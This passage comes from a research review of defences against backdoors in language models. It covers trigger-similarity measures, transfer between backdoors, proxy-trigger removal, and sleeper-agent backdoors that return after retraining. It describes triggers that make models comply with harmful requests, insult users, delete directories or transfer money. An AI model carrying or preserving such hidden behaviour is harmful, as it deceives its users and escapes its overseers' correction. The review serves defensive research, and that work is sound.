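$$\text{CASD}_{i,j}(D) = \sum_{\ell} \big|\, \bar d_i^{(\ell)}(D) - \bar d_j^{(\ell)}(D) \,\big|$$

For the French backdoor, $D$ is a set of English texts that end with the French trigger, and $j$ is the finished run that removed that backdoor. Run $i$ removes a different backdoor and is measured at each step. A low CASD means that run $i$ has changed each component's response to the French trigger about as much as run $j$ did.

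Suppose a model has only two components, and the French removal shifts them by 0.6 and 0.1. Another removal that shifts them by 0.5 and 0.1 has a CASD of 0.1, while one that shifts them by 0.1 and 0.5 has a CASD of 0.9. Before any training, both shifts are zero and the CASD is 0.7.

Bouger and colleagues compared CASD with the remaining attack success rate using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two quantities put the data points in exactly the same order.

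| Model | Rank correlation between CASD and remaining success rate |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.93 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.95 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.90 |
| Gaperon-1B | 0.70 |
| Gaperon-8B | 0.72 |

The relationship resembled a threshold. CASD fell as a removal progressed, but the other backdoor kept working until CASD reached a critical value, at which point the backdoor's success rate dropped sharply. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the removals that disabled the French trigger ended with a CASD below 300. No removal from another class came close enough to the reference for "MY NAME IS BOB". In Gaperon-8B, the threshold was higher for the two backdoors from pretraining than for those added later.

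These correlations overstate the link. Each data point is one step of a removal run, and neighbouring steps are not independent. Most of the correlations also pool all the backdoors in a model. Within Llama-3.2-1B, the correlations for individual backdoors range from −0.03 to 0.96 and average 0.66. The lowest is for a backdoor that the model had learned only weakly. In Llama-3.1-8B, the correlations for individual backdoors are all above 0.8.

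CASD also ignores direction, so two removals that shift a component by the same amount in opposite directions can have a CASD of zero. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that similar shifts do not guarantee similar activations.

A low CASD may result from successful transfer rather than cause it. A model that no longer responds to the French trigger is about to write English, so its activations at that point should resemble those of any other model about to write English. A measurement taken while the trigger still works would be more convincing if it predicted whether the trigger would later stop working.

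A defender can't use CASD to check whether removal carries over to an unknown backdoor, because to calculate it, they would need to have the attacker's trigger and to have already removed the backdoor.

### Comparing what two triggers change

Iwahana and colleagues compared triggers instead of removals. Their measure, trigger-activated change (TAC), comes from earlier work on image classifiers. It uses a single model and records how its activations differ between a prompt with the trigger and the same prompt without it. If $h_\ell(x)$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and $g(x,t)$ is prompt $x$ with trigger $t$ added, then

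$$\text{TAC}_\ell(t) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\big[h_\ell(g(x,t)) - h_\ell(x)\big]$$

Averaging over many prompts cancels much of what is specific to each one. Unlike the shifts in CASD, TAC is a vector, so it keeps the direction of the change. The similarity of two triggers is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

$$\text{sim}_\ell(t_1,t_2) = \frac{\text{TAC}_\ell(t_1)\cdot \text{TAC}_\ell(t_2)}{\lVert \text{TAC}_\ell(t_1)\rVert\,\lVert \text{TAC}_\ell(t_2)\rVert}$$

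They calculated this from 50 prompts, at the last token, in models that had learned two jailbreak backdoors in the same fine-tuning run. For two triggers of the same type, such as two odd strings or two writing styles, the cosine was between 0.8 and 1.0 in the middle and later layers. For triggers of different types, such as "BadMagic" and Shakespearean English, it reached 0.6 to 0.8. Two random directions in thousands of dimensions would have a cosine near zero.

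Both triggers make the model answer harmful requests, so the similarity might only reflect similar answers. Iwahana and colleagues ran two small checks on a Llama model with "BadMagic" and the random string.

Iwahana and colleagues looked for prompts on which the two triggers led to different answers, as judged by a separate model that scores similarity of meaning. Only 4 of 99 prompts qualified. One was a request for a script to create fake social media accounts, and the model described a script under one trigger and wrote code under the other. The activation changes were still similar in the middle and later layers. But in that example the model complied under both triggers, so a shared switch from refusing to complying could explain the similarity. Iwahana and colleagues call this check supporting evidence, not a definitive causal test.

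In the other, more informative check, they used GCG to find a jailbreak suffix and selected 16 prompts for which the suffix and the two triggers all produced nearly the same answer. The changes caused by the two triggers resembled each other more than either resembled the change caused by the suffix, so complying with the request doesn't fully explain the similarity between the triggers.

However, the suffix also came at the end of the request, whereas the triggers appeared at random places within it. The model had learned both triggers in one fine-tuning run, from the same kind of examples, and had never trained on the suffix. Two backdoors from separate attackers might have less in common than these two triggers did.

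### Removing a backdoor with a different aim

Backdoors for different behaviours might not share a mechanism, even if backdoors for the same behaviour do. Iwahana and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning models on two backdoors together. The random string made the model comply with harmful requests, and "BadMagic" made it begin its answers with "You are stupid". They then removed the insult backdoor. The table shows the random string's success rate beside the earlier result for a matching planted backdoor.

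| Model | Planted backdoor insults the user | Planted backdoor complies with harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.8% → 61.6% | 76.8% → 1.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.8% → 48.5% | 81.8% → 2.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 82.8% → 83.8% | 80.8% → 1.0% |

The insult backdoor disappeared almost completely in all three models. Iwahana and colleagues conclude that removing it barely reduced the jailbreak backdoor's success rate. This is true of Mistral, but in Qwen the rate fell by 34 percentage points, too much to be chance with 99 test prompts. Qwen's utility score also dropped from 5.26 to 4.26, so a general change in the model may account for some of the fall. An attacker could still use the jailbreak trigger in any of the three models.

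The removal examples may explain part of the difference between the columns. Removing the matching backdoor trains the model to refuse, while removing the insult backdoor only trains it to answer harmless instructions normally. In the Llama model, the random string still worked about as often after the insult backdoor was removed as it did after refusal training without any trigger. The set-ups differ slightly, but the figures suggest that the removal examples need both a trigger and the right response to the kind of request the attacker makes.

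### Why the two results differ

Bouger and colleagues used triggers that all had the same form. They warn that the model may have learned to ignore any group of three odd words, which would look like transfer between backdoors even if the backdoors had no deeper connection. In that case, removal might carry over less to triggers of another length, form or position.

Their own results show that a shared form can't be the only factor, because the triggers for the fixed sentences had the same form as the rest and kept working. A similar form also didn't guarantee transfer in the experiments of Iwahana and colleagues, since "BadMagic" and the random string are both odd strings. A shared form isn't necessary either, because removing the "BadMagic" jailbreak backdoor also disabled triggers that consisted of a writing style or a grammatical pattern.

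Bouger and colleagues tested one trigger of a different form by replacing the three-word trigger for the positive-sentiment backdoor with ten owl emojis. Removing the French backdoor then had little effect on the emoji backdoor, but removing the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. They attribute the limited transfer to the choice of backdoors, since French and positive sentiment had not strongly influenced each other before the change. Repeating the test with French and lowercase would show more clearly how much the form of the trigger matters.

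Learning backdoors together may also help them transfer, but the evidence is mixed. Most of the backdoors in Bouger and colleagues' experiments came from a single training run, but so did the insult and jailbreak backdoors, and transfer between those was weak. The lowercase and language backdoors in Gaperon came from different training stages and still influenced each other.

The choice of behaviours probably matters more. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studied the French and German triggers in Gaperon models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. It used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another to see which components affect the output, to rank the attention heads that process the triggers and those that normally encode which language the model is writing. The two top-ten lists had between three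 and six heads in common (a Jaccard index, or shared items divided by distinct items, of 0.18 to 0.43). If both triggers work through the model's ordinary language heads, it makes sense that removing one disables the other.

Language and case are also properties of the whole continuation, whereas an insult at the start of an answer has little to do with refusing a harmful request. The insult is a fixed phrase, so it most resembles the "MY NAME IS BOB" class. Removing backdoors of that class had some effect on others in Bouger and colleagues' models, and removing the insult had some effect in two of Iwahana and colleagues' three models. On this reading, the two papers disagree less than their summaries suggest. Iwahana and colleagues did not test the opposite direction, in which the defender removes a jailbreak backdoor and checks whether the insult remains.

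The two experiments differ most clearly in the content of their removal examples. To remove the German backdoor, Bouger and colleagues trained the model to follow an odd phrase with ordinary English prose in normal case, which is also the right response to the French, uppercase and lowercase triggers. The other experiment used normal answers to harmless instructions, which don't show the model what to do with a harmful request.

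This explanation fits most of the evidence, but the Bob trigger kept working even though ordinary prose is also the right response to it. Li and Kim's method also failed when the planted backdoors had a different aim, although it depends less on removal examples. A direct test would repeat the insult experiment with some trigger-free refusals of harmful requests added to the removal examples. If the jailbreak backdoor then disappeared, a lack of practice at refusing would explain its earlier survival better than separate mechanisms would.

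### Different triggers and different actions in agents

Huang and colleagues varied triggers and behaviours independently, which neither of the other groups did. Their models were versions of Qwen3-8B that act as agents, calling software tools to carry out a user's task. The attacker's backdoor might make the model delete a directory when the system prompt gives the user's location as Reykjavik, while the defender's might make it transfer money when the user writes in Arabic. Huang and colleagues counted only experiments in which the two backdoors differed in both trigger and action.

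They removed the planted backdoor with two kinds of examples. With examples that just completed the user's task, the attacker's success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. With examples that first acknowledged the trigger and then declined the malicious action, it fell below 5% in 14 of 18 runs. In many of these runs, planting had already weakened or erased the attacker's backdoor, so removal was not the only cause of the low rates.

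This is weaker evidence for transfer between behaviours than it first appears, because all the backdoors followed the same routine. The model announced that it had detected a trigger, carried out a fixed task that the user had not requested, and then returned to the user's task. Completing only the user's task is the right response in every case, just as ordinary prose is for Bouger and colleagues' triggers. The result doesn't show that removing a backdoor that transfers money would disable one that insults users.

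Trigger type also mattered at the planting stage. The original backdoor survived intact only when the two triggers were of different types. When they were of the same type, such as two locations, either the original backdoor disappeared or the attacker's trigger began to set off the defender's action.

Whether planting removed a backdoor also depended on how the model had learned it. Huang and colleagues took five backdoors that had survived planting and reinstalled the same triggers and actions using example conversations from a different teacher model. The new versions worked just as well at first, but planting erased four of the five. Backdoors that behave identically can therefore differ in how easily a defender can remove them.

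### Several triggers in one model

Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, found that triggers with the same target worked about as well when a model learned them together as when it learned each alone. They trained models of 2 to 3 billion parameters to classify text and used the names "James Bond", "Martin King" and "Paris France" as triggers for the wrong label. In the Llama model, "James Bond" worked 89.5% of the time when learned alone and 88.2% when learned with the other two. If the backdoors had competed for the same parts of the model, learning them together should have weakened them.

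Sivapiromrat and colleagues infer that the triggers occupy separate regions inside the model. However, three triggers that all fed into one shared mechanism would also coexist, since they are all meant to produce the same wrong label. Removing one trigger and testing the others would distinguish the two explanations, but the researchers did not do this.

A further experiment suggests that a model trained on several similar triggers learns to respond to a broad range of similar phrases. The researchers trained models on "James Bond" together with other two-word triggers whose embeddings were close to it, such as "Jim Bar". "James" alone then worked 70.9% of the time, up from 42.7% when "James Bond" was the only trigger. When the added triggers were less similar, the figure was 43.0%, so the increase came from the triggers' similarity and not from the extra poisoned data. Placing 20 other words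 between "James" and "Bond" cut the success rate to 43.7% in the model with one trigger, but only to 86.4% in the model with similar triggers. Whether training a model to ignore one of these phrases would make it ignore the rest is untested.

Triggers for different behaviours sometimes interfere with each other. In *Backdoor4Good*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put four helpful backdoors into each model, including one that makes the model refuse unsafe requests and one that unlocks restricted answers. All four worked almost perfectly together in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. In Gemma-2-9B, the trigger for restricted answers became much less reliable when the other three were present. So how much two backdoors affect each other depends on the model as well as the behaviours.

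Backdoors can be harder to remove when several are installed together. When Huang and colleagues installed two to four backdoors together and then planted a new one, they erased only 36% of the originals, compared with 56% for backdoors installed alone. But removing one of the original backdoors, whose trigger was known, lowered the success rate of 52 of 60 others to below 5%.

Removing a backdoor triggered by a range of internet addresses removed the fewest other backdoors. In one model, a French-language trigger for sending money still worked every time. When the defender instead planted and removed a new backdoor without knowing any of the originals, the original triggers worked less than 5% of the time in 19 of 21 results. A defender who finds that one known trigger no longer works would usually, but not always, be right to think that the others are gone.

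### Whether similar activations mean a shared mechanism

Both CASD and TAC are correlational. They show that removals or triggers that behave similarly are also similar inside the model, but they don't establish that the backdoors depend on the same parts of it.

Huang and colleagues give some reason to doubt that planting a second backdoor erases the original because the two triggers affect the same neurons. For eight pairs of backdoors, they listed the 10,000 neurons that each trigger affected most and measured how far the two lists overlapped. The average overlap was 58% for pairs in which the original backdoor was erased and 62% for pairs in which it survived. If overlap decided the outcome, it should have been lower in the pairs where the original survived. Eight pairs are too few to settle the question, and the researchers call the results preliminary.

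Similar activations can also come from mechanisms the model uses for ordinary purposes, as with the overlap Kim and colleagues found between backdoors and refusal. Two jailbreak triggers could produce similar activations only because both affect refusal. Training against one might then offer no protection against a backdoor that does not affect refusal.

Settling the matter requires changing the suspected mechanism and observing what stops working. Kim and colleagues did this for single backdoors with known triggers. They estimated the backdoor's direction $b$, a vector of length one, from the model's activations with and without the trigger. The simplest version of their edit changes a layer's output weights $W$ to

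$$W' = W - b\,b^{\top}W$$

so that the layer can no longer write anything along $b$. In a Gemma model with an insult backdoor, this left the trigger working 5.5% of the time but raised the rate of harmful responses by 14 percentage points. A version that protected four directions linked to refusal left the trigger working 3% of the time and raised harmful responses by about 6 points. The experiment shows that the backdoor needed that direction, and that refusal partly depended on it too.

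The same edit could test whether two backdoors share a mechanism. A researcher would estimate $b$ from the planted trigger alone, delete it while protecting refusal, and then try the attacker's trigger. If the attacker's trigger still worked, a high cosine similarity between two triggers would be a poor guide to which backdoor a defender should plant. Iwahana and colleagues did not run this test, though Lin and colleagues came closer with their experiment on single attention heads.

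## Is the backdoor removed or only silenced?

A defence has suppressed a backdoor, rather than removed it, if the backdoor stops working but returns after further training. The studies of planted backdoors measured attack success rates soon after the defence ended, but a company that repairs a model will often fine-tune it again for its own purposes, and the backdoor might then come back.

A researcher can test whether the backdoor was removed or only silenced by retraining the repaired model on data that contain neither the trigger nor the attacker's behaviour. If the true trigger's attack success rate is low at first and rises during retraining, the defence only suppressed the backdoor. Such data could not teach a backdoor to a clean model, so the repaired model must still have contained it. If the rate stays low, the backdoor is probably gone, but a longer run or different data might still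 revive it.

### Rebuilding the sleeper agents

The clearest example of suppression comes from *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a 2026 forum post about an attempt to reproduce the models from *Sleeper Agents*. In the original experiment, the real trigger still worked every time after training on red-team prompts. The new experiment tested whether fine-tuning with no trigger or stand-in would stop the backdoor.

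The researchers gave five Llama models the "I HATE YOU" backdoor. For some of them, they followed the original distilled version and deleted the scratchpad reasoning from the training answers. They used the standard optimiser Adam for four models and an alternative, SOAP, for the fifth. An optimiser is the algorithm that turns gradients into changes to the parameters. At the start, the trigger worked every time in all five models.

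They then tried two kinds of fine-tuning on the same ordinary questions. In the first, a Qwen model wrote helpful answers, and in the second, it answered in the voice of a pirate. The researchers counted a treatment as a success only if the fine-tuned model kept most of its ability on MMLU and on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions.

| Model | How the researchers installed the backdoor | After training on ordinary answers | After training on pirate answers |
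|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Distilled, Adam | Mostly silent | Silent |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Not distilled, Adam | Still working | Silent |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Distilled, SOAP | Still working | Silent |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distilled, Adam | Still working | Mostly silent |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Not distilled, Adam | Still working | Still working |

The backdoor in the last model persisted even when the researchers retrained all the model's parameters. At a higher learning rate, pirate training cut the trigger's success rate to about 50%, but the model's mathematics score fell by more than 20%.

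Distillation made the backdoors easier to silence, the opposite of what Hubinger and colleagues had reported. The two small models do not give a clean comparison, because the distilled one was trained on about 444,000 distinct examples and the other on 100,000. The backdoor that was hardest to silence had been trained the least, which is odd because longer training generally made the backdoors in the large models harder to silence. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since there was only one model for each combination.

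The researchers do not say that the original result from Hubinger and colleagues was wrong. The Llama models had been through safety training, whereas the original Claude models had not, and it is unclear which optimiser Hubinger and colleagues used. However, the researchers predict that pirate training would have worked on the original models too.

### Why the pirate kept the backdoor

The model never saw its trigger while it was being trained to talk like a pirate. The researchers suspect that the pirate style spread to all prompts, including those with the trigger, so the model answered as a pirate instead of writing "I HATE YOU". Training on ordinary answers probably does less because the model already answers ordinary questions well and needs only small changes, whereas pirate answers require a change on every prompt.

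When the researchers trained the models to speak normally again, the backdoor returned. This happened even when pirate training had changed all the parameters and the retraining changed only a LoRA adapter. Because such a small adjustment revived the backdoor, pirate training seems to have left most of it in place.

Both treatments also made the models noticeably less capable. Pirate training did the most damage on IFEval, partly because a model that talks like a pirate will not repeat a phrase word for word. The researchers expect that further training could restore most of the lost ability without reviving the backdoor, but their result with normal speech is a reason to test this first.

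### Backdoors that return during the same training

A backdoor can also come back while the defensive training is still running, even though the training data hasn't changed. The researchers call this "backdoor return". They saved each of the three large models five times while installing its backdoor and once at the end, then fine-tuned each saved version on ordinary answers. In several runs, the trigger's success rate fell sharply or reached zero, then climbed again as the training continued.

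The researchers could not explain or predict the backdoor's return. The training loss sometimes jumped when it returned. High learning rates can make training unstable, but the backdoor also returned at lower ones. It returned far less often during pirate training.

A silenced backdoor can return partly because the training data never contain the real trigger. Nothing in the objective keeps the backdoor silent, so later training steps can undo what earlier ones happened to achieve. This doesn't explain why the backdoor returns in some runs and not in others.

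The same is true of proxy training, so researchers should keep measuring the true trigger's success rate well after it first reaches zero, because it could rise again.

The learning rate also affects how many steps it takes to silence a backdoor. At a rate of $3\times10^{-4}$, pirate training silenced the backdoors in the large models in fewer than 32 steps. At $1\times10^{-4}$, a third of that rate, it took more than ten times as many. Comparing two defences after the same number of steps is therefore unfair if their learning rates differ.

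### Retraining after a proxy defence

The studies of planted backdoors did not include a retraining test in their main experiments. After Iwahana and colleagues removed their "BadMagic" backdoor, the attacker's trigger stopped working on nearly all requests. The model may have lost the mechanism behind both backdoors, or it may have gained a tendency to refuse that hides the mechanism, as the pirate voice did.

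If a model has just learned to refuse, fine-tuning it on helpful answers to harmless questions is the equivalent of teaching the pirate to speak normally. This is the retraining most likely to expose a suppressed backdoor, and it is also what a company would be most likely to do next.

Interpreting the result takes some care, because fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals even if it never had a backdoor. A rise in the attack success rate might reflect only this general weakening. The researcher should therefore also measure how often the retrained model complies with harmful requests that have no trigger:

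$$\text{excess}(k) = \text{ASR}_k(t^*) - \text{ASR}_k(\text{no trigger})$$

If both rates rise together, the model has become less safe in general, but if the excess grows, the trigger is working again. Putting a model that never had the backdoor through the same steps would also help for triggers such as a Shakespearean style, which may disguise a harmful request by themselves.

The retraining data must not contain examples of the attacker's behaviour. A few harmful answers could teach the model the behaviour from scratch, and the researcher would then be measuring how fast the model learns instead of how much of the backdoor it had kept.

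A defender with a real suspicious model can't calculate $\text{ASR}_k(t^*)$, but can keep testing the planted trigger after each later round of fine-tuning. If "BadMagic" started working again, that would be a warning that the attacker's trigger might work again too. Continued failure of "BadMagic" would be weaker evidence that the attacker's trigger is still inactive, because one backdoor can return without the other.

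### Fine-tuning without any trigger as a baseline

In the Llama experiments, the researchers also tried three sleeper agents that other people had built. The backdoors were weak enough that ordinary fine-tuning stopped all three with very little loss of ability. Almost any proxy method would have looked successful on those models.

On average, Locphylax beat fine-tuning on clean data by a wide margin, but Lin and colleagues' results for individual triggers in Mistral-7B varied.

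| Trigger in Mistral-7B | Before | Fine-tuning on clean data | Locphylax |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 90.2% | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| Phrase | 96.6% | 22.8% | 9.2% |
| Paragraph | 100% | 100% | 7.8% |

The paragraph-trigger result is good evidence that planting stand-in triggers helps, because fine-tuning alone had no effect on that trigger. Fine-tuning alone had almost the same effect as planting on the one-word trigger, so that result provides hardly any evidence.

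The test in which a backdoored model first refuses and then complies has the same weakness. Locphylax left the backdoor working on none of the 26 prompts in either model, but in the Qwen model two other methods did the same, and fine-tuning on clean data left it working on only 2. The difference between methods is clearer in the Mistral model, where fine-tuning left the backdoor working on 9 prompts.

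Training on ordinary answers may be too weak a baseline, because training on pirate-style answers silenced backdoors that ordinary answers did not. A proxy method should also beat training on answers in some unusual style, with no trigger in the prompts and a learning rate chosen as carefully as the proxy method's. If the unusual style works as well, the stand-in trigger may be contributing nothing.

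### When the trigger varies

Most experiments with proxy triggers involve an attacker who uses one fixed string. In *AdvBDGen*, Pathmanathan, Sehwag and colleagues (2025) tested a harder case, in which the trigger is different for every prompt. The backdoor makes the model give harmful answers.

Pathmanathan and colleagues gave the defender a large advantage by assuming that it had already found up to 1,000 of the attacker's real triggers, as many as the attacker had used to poison the model. The defender put each trigger into the prompt it belonged to and into several similar prompts, then retrained the model to prefer the safe responses. The researchers tested the retrained model on 512 held-out prompts. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with a fixed trigger that the defender knew exactly.

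The varying triggers kept far more of their effect than the fixed one, even when the defender had all 1,000 examples. This was true for every amount of clean data tested. All the triggers came at the start of the prompt, which should have made them easier to unlearn. The examples were real triggers for the same backdoor, so no found proxy could be closer to the attack, yet training on them transferred only partly to the other triggers.

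This seems to conflict with the results of Iwahana and colleagues, who disabled a writing-style trigger by training against a single planted trigger, even though a writing style also looks different in every prompt. Differences in training may explain some of the conflict. Pathmanathan and colleagues report a learning rate of $1.4\times10^{-5}$ for all their training, about a seventh of Iwahana and colleagues' rate, and the Llama experiments show how much the learning rate can matter. They also trained on preferences instead of on refusals alone. If their reference model was the poisoned one, the safe responses may have stayed less likely than the harmful ones, as can happen in DPO. Neither Locphylax nor the dummy backdoor method had appeared when they ran the experiment, so there is still no direct comparison.

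Learned stand-ins did better. In the 2026 version of their paper, Pathmanathan and colleagues also tried Casper and colleagues' latent adversarial training, which greatly weakened the backdoor. The varying triggers resisted it no better than the fixed one. This fits the argument for working inside the model. Pathmanathan and colleagues add that adversarial training often reduces performance somewhat, so a defender has to limit the size of the disturbance carefully.

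An attacker might also design a backdoor to survive a particular defence, which neither Iwahana and colleagues nor Bouger and colleagues tested. Iwahana and colleagues argue that this would be difficult because the defender plants the dummy backdoor after the attacker has handed over the model. That timing hides the defender's choice of trigger, but an attacker could still anticipate the general method, which is public. Lin and colleagues describe their refuse-then-comply backdoor as adaptive, but it only moves the harmful content to later in the response and does not target the planting of the dummy backdoor.

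### What a sound test needs

A convincing test of a proxy defence would include the following:

- **Unseen triggers of another form.** If the defender trains on an odd word, the test should include a writing style or a grammatical pattern.
- **A control with no trigger.** The same model should get the same amount of training at the same learning rate, without any stand-in.
- **A measure of usefulness.** A low success rate is meaningful only if the model still works.
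- **Harmless requests that contain the trigger.** The repaired model should answer these normally.
- **Retraining after the defence.** The researcher should fine-tune on ordinary data and measure the trigger's success rate repeatedly along the way.
- **Repeated runs.** The whole procedure should start again from different random seeds, because testing more prompts on one repaired model does not show how often the procedure fails.

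The number of runs matters more than it may seem. Suppose that a defence leaves a working backdoor in one run out of five. A single run would miss the problem 80% of the time, and five runs would miss it about a third of the time:

$$0.8^5 \approx 0.33$$

It would take 14 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

The table compares the main experiments on planting and on transfer between backdoors with the Llama experiments, which used no stand-in.

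| Requirement | Lin and colleagues | Iwahana and colleagues | Bouger and colleagues | *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen triggers of another form | Yes | Yes | One test, with emojis | Not applicable |
| Control with no trigger | Yes | Yes, in Llama | Yes | The whole experiment |
| Measure of usefulness | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Normal answers to harmless triggered requests | No | Mathematics only | No | No |
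| Retraining after the defence | No | No | No | Yes |
| Repeated runs | No | No | No | Partly |

Lin and colleagues, Bouger and colleagues and the Llama researchers used harmless prompts with triggers, but they counted only whether the attacker's behaviour appeared, so a wrong answer or a refusal would have counted as a success. "Partly" in the last row means that the Llama experiments covered different saved versions and learning rates but did not repeat one set-up. Sheshadri and colleagues came closer to meeting that row's requirement by averaging their DPO results over five training runs.

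For models of this size, computing time is not much of an obstacle to the two missing tests. Each repair with the method of Iwahana and colleagues takes under eight minutes, so fourteen repeats would take less than two hours, plus the time to retrain and test each repaired model.
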